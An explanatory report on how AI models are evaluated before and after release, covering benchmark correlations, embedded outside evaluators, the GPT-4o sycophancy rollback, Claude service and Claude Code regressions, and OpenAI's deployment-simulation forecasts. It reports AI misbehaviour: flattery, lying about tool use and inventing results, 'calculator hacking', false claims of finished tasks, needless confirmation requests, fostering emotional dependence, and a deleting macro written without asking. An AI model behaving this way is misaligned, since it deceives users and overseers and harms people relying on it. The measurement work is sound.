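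Expert reviewers can give information about a model's reasoning that rerunning a test would not. Besides scoring GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI had several mathematicians read its solutions. They mostly liked them, though some found parts of the explanations imprecise. In an earlier, less favourable review for Epoch, mathematicians who studied o3-mini's reasoning said it lacked creativity and depth, and one compared it to a keen graduate student who has read a lot without really absorbing it. Only about 18% of o3-mini's wrong solutions were very close to correct.

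### When benchmarks agree with one another

Because any one test might be faulty, it seems reasonable to check whether many tests agree. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they have in common, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was almost as high for benchmarks from different subjects, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for benchmarks from the same subject (0.79). Epoch takes this as support for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

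Individual correlations can be unreliable because Epoch required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. But chance would produce negative correlations as often as positive ones, so it can't explain a median of 0.73 across the whole collection of tests.

A more serious problem is that newer models beat older ones on almost any benchmark, so two tests that cover a long period will tend to agree even if they measure different abilities. METR's time horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Epoch itself points out this problem, and adds that benchmarks covering only recent models might disagree on how to rank some of them. A customer choosing between this month's leading models should therefore expect less agreement than 0.73 suggests.

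Even perfect data on correlations between tests would leave out how the scores relate to real work. Suppose every benchmark measures the same underlying quality, T, plus some noise of its own:

score = 0.8 × T + 0.6 × noise

If T and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1, any two benchmarks will correlate at 0.64. Now suppose T correlates with usefulness at work at some value r, and the noise doesn't correlate with it at all. Each benchmark's correlation with usefulness is then 0.8 × r:

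| Correlation of T with usefulness (r) | Two benchmarks with each other | One benchmark with usefulness | Average of 15 benchmarks with usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The second column is the same in every row, so someone who sees only benchmark scores can't tell which row describes the real world. Adding more benchmarks makes their average a more precise measure of T, but the average can never predict usefulness better than T does. Most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks that software can grade, so T may partly be skill at tasks of that kind rather than usefulness.

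If a model scores high on several benchmarks, a fault in one test, such as leaked answers, is unlikely to be the reason, because it wouldn't raise the model's scores on the others. Epoch may also be right that a general ability explains the agreement between benchmarks. But the high agreement between different subjects also means weak discriminant validity, so a coding benchmark's ranking is weak evidence about coding in particular.

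The ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, but this adds little reassurance because Epoch calculates the index from those same benchmarks. Epoch's trial of models on its own staff's work is a better check, and even the models with the highest ECI scores fell short in that trial.

### What outsiders get to see

All of these checks depend on what the developer lets outsiders use. Outsiders with only public access can't test a model until it is released, but companies make many important decisions earlier, including whether to use a model internally or release it. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, but these arrangements usually give the company a say in what testers publish. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted from its evaluation of GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said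 that none of it affected the conclusions, though readers could not check this themselves.

Several companies went further for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

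That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence is too sensitive to publish, so a trusted outsider should examine it and report a conclusion. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Six METR employees have the highest level, which includes company hardware and office space.

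OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate agreement. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The terms for the other two appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and in the extracts from Apollo's announcement quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

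| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
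| What the company can keep out of the report | Narrowly defined passages | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

All three evaluators can say publicly if redactions weaken the evidence for their conclusions. This is an important protection because readers can then place less trust in the result, but it doesn't let them check the result themselves.

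Transluce's project is the most direct check on whether internal scores are trustworthy, because it examines the tests themselves. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and its staff can read transcripts of earlier test runs and compare OpenAI's evaluations with their own, which nobody could do by rerunning a public benchmark. But they have only six weeks, and Transluce says their access is not comparable to an employee's. They also can't publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

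Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the company has fallen well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

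The restriction on conversations seems particularly harmful. An evaluator can rerun any test it knows about, but it may need an employee to tell it about a test the company abandoned after a bad result. The evaluator can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, which partly makes up for the restriction.

Outside testers can lack time as well as access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and another researcher investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. When outside investigators rely on AI to read the evidence, its judgements need to be checked against those of human experts,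 as with any other automatic grader.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for reproducible evaluations whose results also hold outside the test environment. For models that carry systemic risk, it calls for independent external evaluators as well as internal testing. A company can skip the external evaluators if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for evaluators early and found none who were qualified.

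The second exception may matter in practice because few organisations can do this work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build more capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. For now, each company chooses its own evaluators and negotiates the terms with them.

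## What has real use revealed that tests before release missed?

Even an outside evaluator with good access has to choose what to test, and users try far more than any evaluator could. By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Their reactions can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, as long as the company can tell those faults from the normal variation in answer quality. Three times between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic made changes that passed its checks, learned from users that its product had got worse, and published an explanation. The companies chose what to disclose, but their explanations are unusually specific about what the tests measured.

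### Signals from users and their biases

The most controlled evidence from real use comes from A/B tests, in which a company gives a small group of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, as it does in uplift trials, but the company learns only about the outcomes it measures, which mostly indicate whether people like the model. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) explains that the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. People return to a useful assistant, but they may also return to one that flatters them.

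| Signal | What it records | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Differences between versions in ratings, preferences and return visits | Favours what people like immediately |
| Ratings | Clicks on thumbs up or thumbs down | Covers only people who click, and favours agreeable answers |
| Complaints | Users' own descriptions of a fault | Come from vocal users, and rarely from people who enjoy a bad answer |
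| Usage logs | Conversations, settings and actions | Reveal only what the company looks for and is allowed to read |
| Incident reports | Periods when the service failed | Cover failed requests better than poor answers |

Usage logs are the fullest record of real use, but someone has to decide what to search them for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

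*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that doesn't need a list of known faults. AI judges find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. In one of them, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or making a backup. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and reported losing all their data. The method will tend to miss bad answers that users enjoy, because it starts from conversations in which they become unhappy.

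Incident reports work well for outright failures because a computer can count failed requests automatically. For example, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists elevated errors on 27 November and a fix six minutes after the first notice. A count of failed requests doesn't include fluent answers that are slightly worse than the previous day's.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

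In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for responses like those users had given a thumbs up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

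OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which used fixed datasets to measure things like maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

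Some experts who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By either account, OpenAI had a warning and gave more weight to quantitative results. The blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, considers this the company's biggest mistake.

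The A/B test was also a weak check on this update because thumbs ratings were among its measures, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on them. The company should have expected a good result whether or not the answers had improved in any other way. Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a model on Chatbot Arena data.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and vocal users immediately complained about the flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

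OpenAI recovered quickly, but the version it restored was also flattering. It dated from late March, and Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. In March, he and other OpenAI leaders had received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person had. So people had been using a model with an earlier form of the problem for about a month without a comparable outcry, perhaps because many of those affected were pleased with it.

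Some of the possible harm is also rare. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause them. Suppose a new version doubled that rate. In an A/B test with 10,000 users on each version, OpenAI would expect 7 cases with the old one and 14 with the new one, a difference that could well be chance. It would need about 34,000 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. OpenAI had more than enough users for that, but in April 2025 it wasn't counting such cases.

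OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned an extra testing phase with volunteers.

### Infrastructure faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the company's failure in August and September 2025 to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its models. From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Later that month, a second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third could exclude the most probable next word from a model's choices.

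On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing, and users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

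Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. It says the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding test that checks only the finished program would still pass it after such a recovery. Anthropic also wasn't continuously running quality tests on the systems that served its users. A test on a correctly configured server can't detect that other requests are going to the wrong server.

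Early on, users' reports would have been hard to interpret too. Suppose people give a thumbs down to 1% of normal answers and 5% of answers from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises from 1% to only 1.03%, which a change in the mix of users could easily hide. If 16% do, it rises to 1.64%. Anthropic saw negative reports spike on 29 August, but it didn't immediately connect the spike to a traffic change that seemed routine.

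Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month. It stopped the stray characters on 2 September and deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. The routing fix took another two weeks to reach every cloud platform. The remaining bug was especially hard to diagnose because its behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. They reversed the change that had triggered it on two models, the first on 4 September and the second on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about the second model fitted the same bug.

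Anthropic's announcement at the time covered only part of the problems. Willison quotes the company as saying that a faulty software rollout had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, ending on 28 August. By then the routing error had been affecting Sonnet 4 for more than three weeks.

Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and that it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters.

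### Three changes to Claude Code

Seven months later, users complained that Claude Code had got worse again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the product:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Result of checks before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
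| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use |
| Instruction to write much shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing |

Anthropic's tests did detect that lower effort made the output worse, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. Most users didn't switch back to high effort, though they could, so they would have seemed content to anyone looking at a log of settings. But when Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the new default on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, one user replied that they hadn't known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived".

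The deletion bug came from a change meant to save time and money. After a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it cleared it on every later turn. The model then kept working without its earlier reasons for choosing its approach. A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour would not trigger the bug. An unrelated internal experiment also made the bug hard for Anthropic to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

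Anthropic found the performance loss from the shorter messages only during the investigation, when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Scores on one of those tests dropped 3%. With many tests, at least one score is likely to drop by chance, but this one dropped for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes a fluke less likely.

Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by sending feedback through the product or posting reproducible examples online. It began investigating their reports in early March and released the last fix on 20 April. By then, several users had cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints, according to Fortune (2026).

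The company said it would have more staff use the exact public version, test every system prompt change on each model, and gradually release changes that might reduce quality. Its 2025 improvements may have helped it immediately confirm this time that the systems running its models were working properly, but the new faults were in the product built around the models.

### The tasks needed to detect a small drop

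A 3% drop can be hard to see in a test. Anthropic doesn't give the starting score or the number of tasks, so suppose that a change lowers a model's success rate from 80% to 77%. If each version attempts its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks needed per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real (80% power). The middle bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, smaller drops take far more tasks to detect. A fall from 80% to 79% would take about 25,600 tasks per version.

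The developer can do much better by giving both versions the same tasks. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail say nothing about which is better, so only the tasks whose outcome changes matter. Suppose 10% of outcomes change, with 6.5% of tasks going from success to failure and 3.5% from failure to success. The middle bracket then becomes 0.10 − 0.03², and the answer falls to about 860. The saving depends on how many outcomes change:

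| Share of tasks whose outcome changes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 34% (outcomes unrelated) | 2,940 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 5% | 430 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended this kind of comparison to AI researchers. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied it to 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that it typically cut the number of tasks needed by a factor of 2.15. The saving should be larger for two versions of one model, because they disagree on fewer tasks than different models do. Even so, if 10% of outcomes changed, a benchmark of 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, would detect the 3-point drop only 57% of the time.

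Some test results change even when nothing is wrong with the model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran a small Llama model with changes that shouldn't affect quality in theory, such as different hardware, and 1.3% to 2.8% of its results flipped between success and failure. To tell whether a model has become worse, a developer therefore has to check whether more tasks went from success to failure than the reverse. With over 20,000 tasks, this method detected a real drop of only 0.3 points in a larger model.

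Running a large set of tasks for every small change to a model would be expensive, but the developer can leave out tasks whose results don't flip between right and wrong. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on one large benchmark, with some added randomness, and removed the tasks that never flipped. This nearly halved the benchmark and kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions of the model had produced. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that chance variation in a model's answers usually affects scores more than chance in the choice of questions, so averaging over several attempts can reveal much smaller differences.

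All these calculations assume the developer estimated the noise correctly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If they were 50% too small, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about a third of the time. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore real alarms. As a simple check, the paper's method compares two samples from the same model to confirm that the test finds no difference.

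Testing on more tasks would have helped catch the problem with the shorter messages, but not the deletion bug or GPT-4o's flattery. Running 3,000 fresh coding sessions instead of 30 would still have missed the bug, and a longer maths test still wouldn't measure flattery.

### When users' reactions mislead

User feedback can also mislead developers, so these cases don't justify simply trusting users over tests. Users' ratings helped cause the GPT-4o failure, and users in the A/B test approved of the result. The people who complained were a vocal group, and most users may have liked the update. OpenAI still had good reason to withdraw it, because its own rules discourage sycophancy whether or not people enjoy it.

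Complaints also appear when nothing has changed. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in the second half of 2023, and that the company denied making significant changes to its models after release. Luck alone can produce convincing complaints. If 100,000 people each give a model ten tasks a day and it succeeds on 80% of them, about 3,300 people will see at least five failures on any given day and could honestly report that the model seemed broken.

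If the success rate fell 3 points to 77%, the number of people with such a bad day would rise by over 70%, to about 5,700. Complaints could therefore be a sensitive signal for a company that knew their normal level. In practice, that level also changes with news coverage, new users and what people are attempting. Anthropic said in both of its accounts that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

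Some users also have trouble noticing a decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user who pointed out that a programmer working with the model can see a drop in quality and correct for it, but in an automated process the drop may go unnoticed until several tasks later. A company that relies on complaints will therefore hear less about declines in automated use.

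Users can also notice a real problem but mistake its cause. During the Claude Code decline, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presented an analysis by Claude of 6,852 session files and linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users. bcherny replied that this change affected only the display. The files on users' computers no longer contained the reasoning, so the analysis could have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. InfoQ notes that the symptoms in the analysis closely matched the three causes Anthropic later identified, though the company didn't confirm every claim. The analysis was good evidence that Claude Code had got worse, but finding the cause required access to Anthropic's own systems.

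### Limits set by privacy

Reading the conversation is usually the best way to investigate a complaint, but it may contain confidential code or details about the user's health. Anthropic restricts how and when its engineers can see conversations, especially those users haven't submitted as feedback. In its 2025 account, the company says these controls protected users but kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

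A user can get around this by choosing to share a conversation. In another Hacker News exchange, a user supplied the reference numbers of five feedback reports, and bcherny read the transcripts. Records of the user's settings were enough to rule out the lower default as the cause, because they showed that every request was sent at high effort. Finding a better explanation required reading the answers. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as a software version, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

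Conversations that people submit are a biased sample, since most people who submit one have already noticed a problem. OpenAI's automated search avoids that bias by covering millions of conversations, but only from users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may well do more sensitive work, and faults that mainly affect them would be harder to find. A developer that replayed past conversations through a new model before releasing it would have the same gap.

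## Can behaviour in deployment be forecast before release?

A developer can replay past conversations through a new model to find faults and estimate how common each will be after release. The estimate is the share of new replies with that fault, and it relies on the conversations being a fair sample of what users ask. OpenAI published a method based on this idea, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. The method allows an unusually direct check against real use, because the internal score and the result after release are both rates of the same behaviour.

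### How Deployment Simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an earlier model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
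4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the automatic grader's instructions for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the graders flag 20 of 200,000 simulated replies as harassment, for example, the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 replies.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern prohibited content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. An older model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the last reply in each conversation.

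The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after release. GPT-5.4 is the best test of the method because it is the only one of the three for which they finalised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

### How close the forecasts came

The researchers measure the error of a forecast as a ratio:

error = the larger of (forecast / actual) and (actual / forecast)

The error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. The researchers use a ratio because the rates range from about one per 100,000 to over 300, and a miss of five would be large at the low end but small at the high end. They add half a case to every count to avoid dividing by zero.

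OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. The median error was 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. In the figures Williams and colleagues list, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 correlate with its actual rates at about 0.88. The actual rates for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study, correlate with those same GPT-5.4 rates at about 0.87. By this measure, assuming that nothing would change would have worked almost as well as running the simulation.

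Individual behaviours are more informative. Here are six of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
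| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The rate of lying about tools, which includes inventing a tool's results, tripled. The simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly.

The forecast failed worst on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast implied that GPT-5.4 had nearly stopped doing this, but the rate more than tripled.

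For prohibited content and sensitive conversations, the forecast was too low for eight of the 11 behaviours. In a safety test, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

### Did it beat simpler forecasts?

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was to assume that each behaviour's rate would be the same as for GPT-5.2. The other was to use OpenAI's existing safety tests, which are made deliberately difficult by using real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. These tests cover only nine of the 20 behaviours.

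The researchers had to calibrate failure rates on difficult prompts before using them to forecast rates in ordinary use. For each behaviour, they fitted a line to three earlier models' test scores and actual rates on logarithmic scales, then read off the value for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for this. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the calibrated forecast was 0.7 cases per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation's forecast was 12.0.

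The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. OpenAI's summary calls the forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the April update.

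| Version of the comparison | Behaviours on which the simulation beat "no change" | Behaviours on which it beat difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March forecasts | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April forecasts | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-values are for the average score across behaviours, not the number of wins. A forecast scores badly if the observed number of cases was improbable under it, and this scoring penalises errors on common behaviours most.

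The simulation probably beats calibrated difficult prompts, though Williams and colleagues say the final result shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. There is no good evidence that it beats assuming no change. Those two methods are closer to even than the average suggests, because the average depends heavily on a few common behaviours and would favour the simulation if fabricated facts were excluded. But a company deciding in early March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set of forecasts, which didn't clearly beat either alternative.

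### Forecasting the direction of change

A company often needs to know only whether a problem will get better or worse. To forecast this, the researchers compared simulations of the new and old models, so any bias that affects both equally cancels out. For hate, the simulations underestimated the rates for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but correctly showed an increase.

Over three releases, the nine kinds of prohibited content that the difficult prompts cover gave 27 changes to forecast:

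| Size of the actual change | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

This is the strongest result in favour of the method for the large changes. But all five extra correct answers concern only two behaviours, extremism and violent wrongdoing. In the three extremism cases, no model had failed on any of the difficult prompts, so that test gave a tie, which counted as wrong. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell by a third but the actual rate rose by two thirds. The difficult prompts also got the direction of that change wrong.

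For the small changes, neither method did much better than guessing, but mistakes there matter less.

Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change by 1.5-fold and can only look at the size of the change in the simulation. Going by the published rates, the simulated change was at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases. The direction was right in ten of those, and the actual change was that large in seven. A large simulated change is therefore a useful warning, but it can be a false alarm.

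The same difficulty affects a favourable figure about the size of the forecasts. For eight of the 11 GPT-5.4 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation came closer than a forecast of no change. But the researchers selected these behaviours because their rates had changed that much, so a forecast of no change had to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold for all of them. For the other nine behaviours, where a forecast of no change had to be nearly right, the simulation came closer in only three.

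### Where the large errors came from

A forecast can fail because users start asking for different things or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it answer a sample of its own users' conversations again. Call the resulting rate the replay rate. Then:

forecast / actual = (forecast / replay) × (replay / actual)

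The forecast and the replay use the same model and simulation but different user conversations, so the first ratio shows the effect of changes in what people ask. The replay and the actual rate come from the same model and period of use, so the second ratio shows the effect of an unrealistic simulation. These effects can partly or fully cancel out. If the first ratio is 2 and the second is 0.5, the forecast matches the actual rate by luck.

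Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic one, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, this is encouraging, because a company can improve its own software even though it can't control what users will ask. But a simulation on separate software would still miss faults in the live system, such as Claude's routing error.

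Changes in what people ask still matter. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within a single release than from one release to the next. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might work better. They can't be sure, because OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's system prompt during those periods.

Improving the simulation has made it harder to check old forecasts. OpenAI estimated rates for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4. When it released GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said it had changed the simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with what happened. It did replay GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5 and found a median error of 1.5. Neither the model nor the users' requests had changed, so the simulation still wasn't fully realistic. OpenAI could still check old forecasts after changing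 the simulation if it kept a copy of the old version and ran both for one release.

### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

A behaviour has to be identified before its rate can be forecast. The search in step three is meant to find behaviours that nobody has thought of, which a fixed set of tests can't do. The researchers know of one significant new misbehaviour that appeared in ChatGPT over these releases, the calculator hacking that began with GPT-5.1. The automated search found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but the researchers already knew about it by then and it was fairly common, so this is only modest evidence that the search would find something rarer.

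For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the search of real conversations found none. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations they sampled, and almost certainly at least ten times. The threshold depends on the assumption that the search never misses a behaviour that appears ten times, which nobody has shown.

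### What the forecasts leave out

The simulation covers one reply at a time, so it can show that a new model flatters a user in its next message, but not how the user responds or how the two affect each other over weeks. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve forecasts of the 20 behaviours OpenAI was counting, but a grader can identify all of those in a single reply.

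The ChatGPT conversations are also a filtered sample. They exclude users who don't let OpenAI use their data, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, any conversation with an attached file, and all use through OpenAI's API. The outcomes come from the same sample, so a good match between forecast and outcome is weak evidence of how a model behaves with a company's confidential documents.

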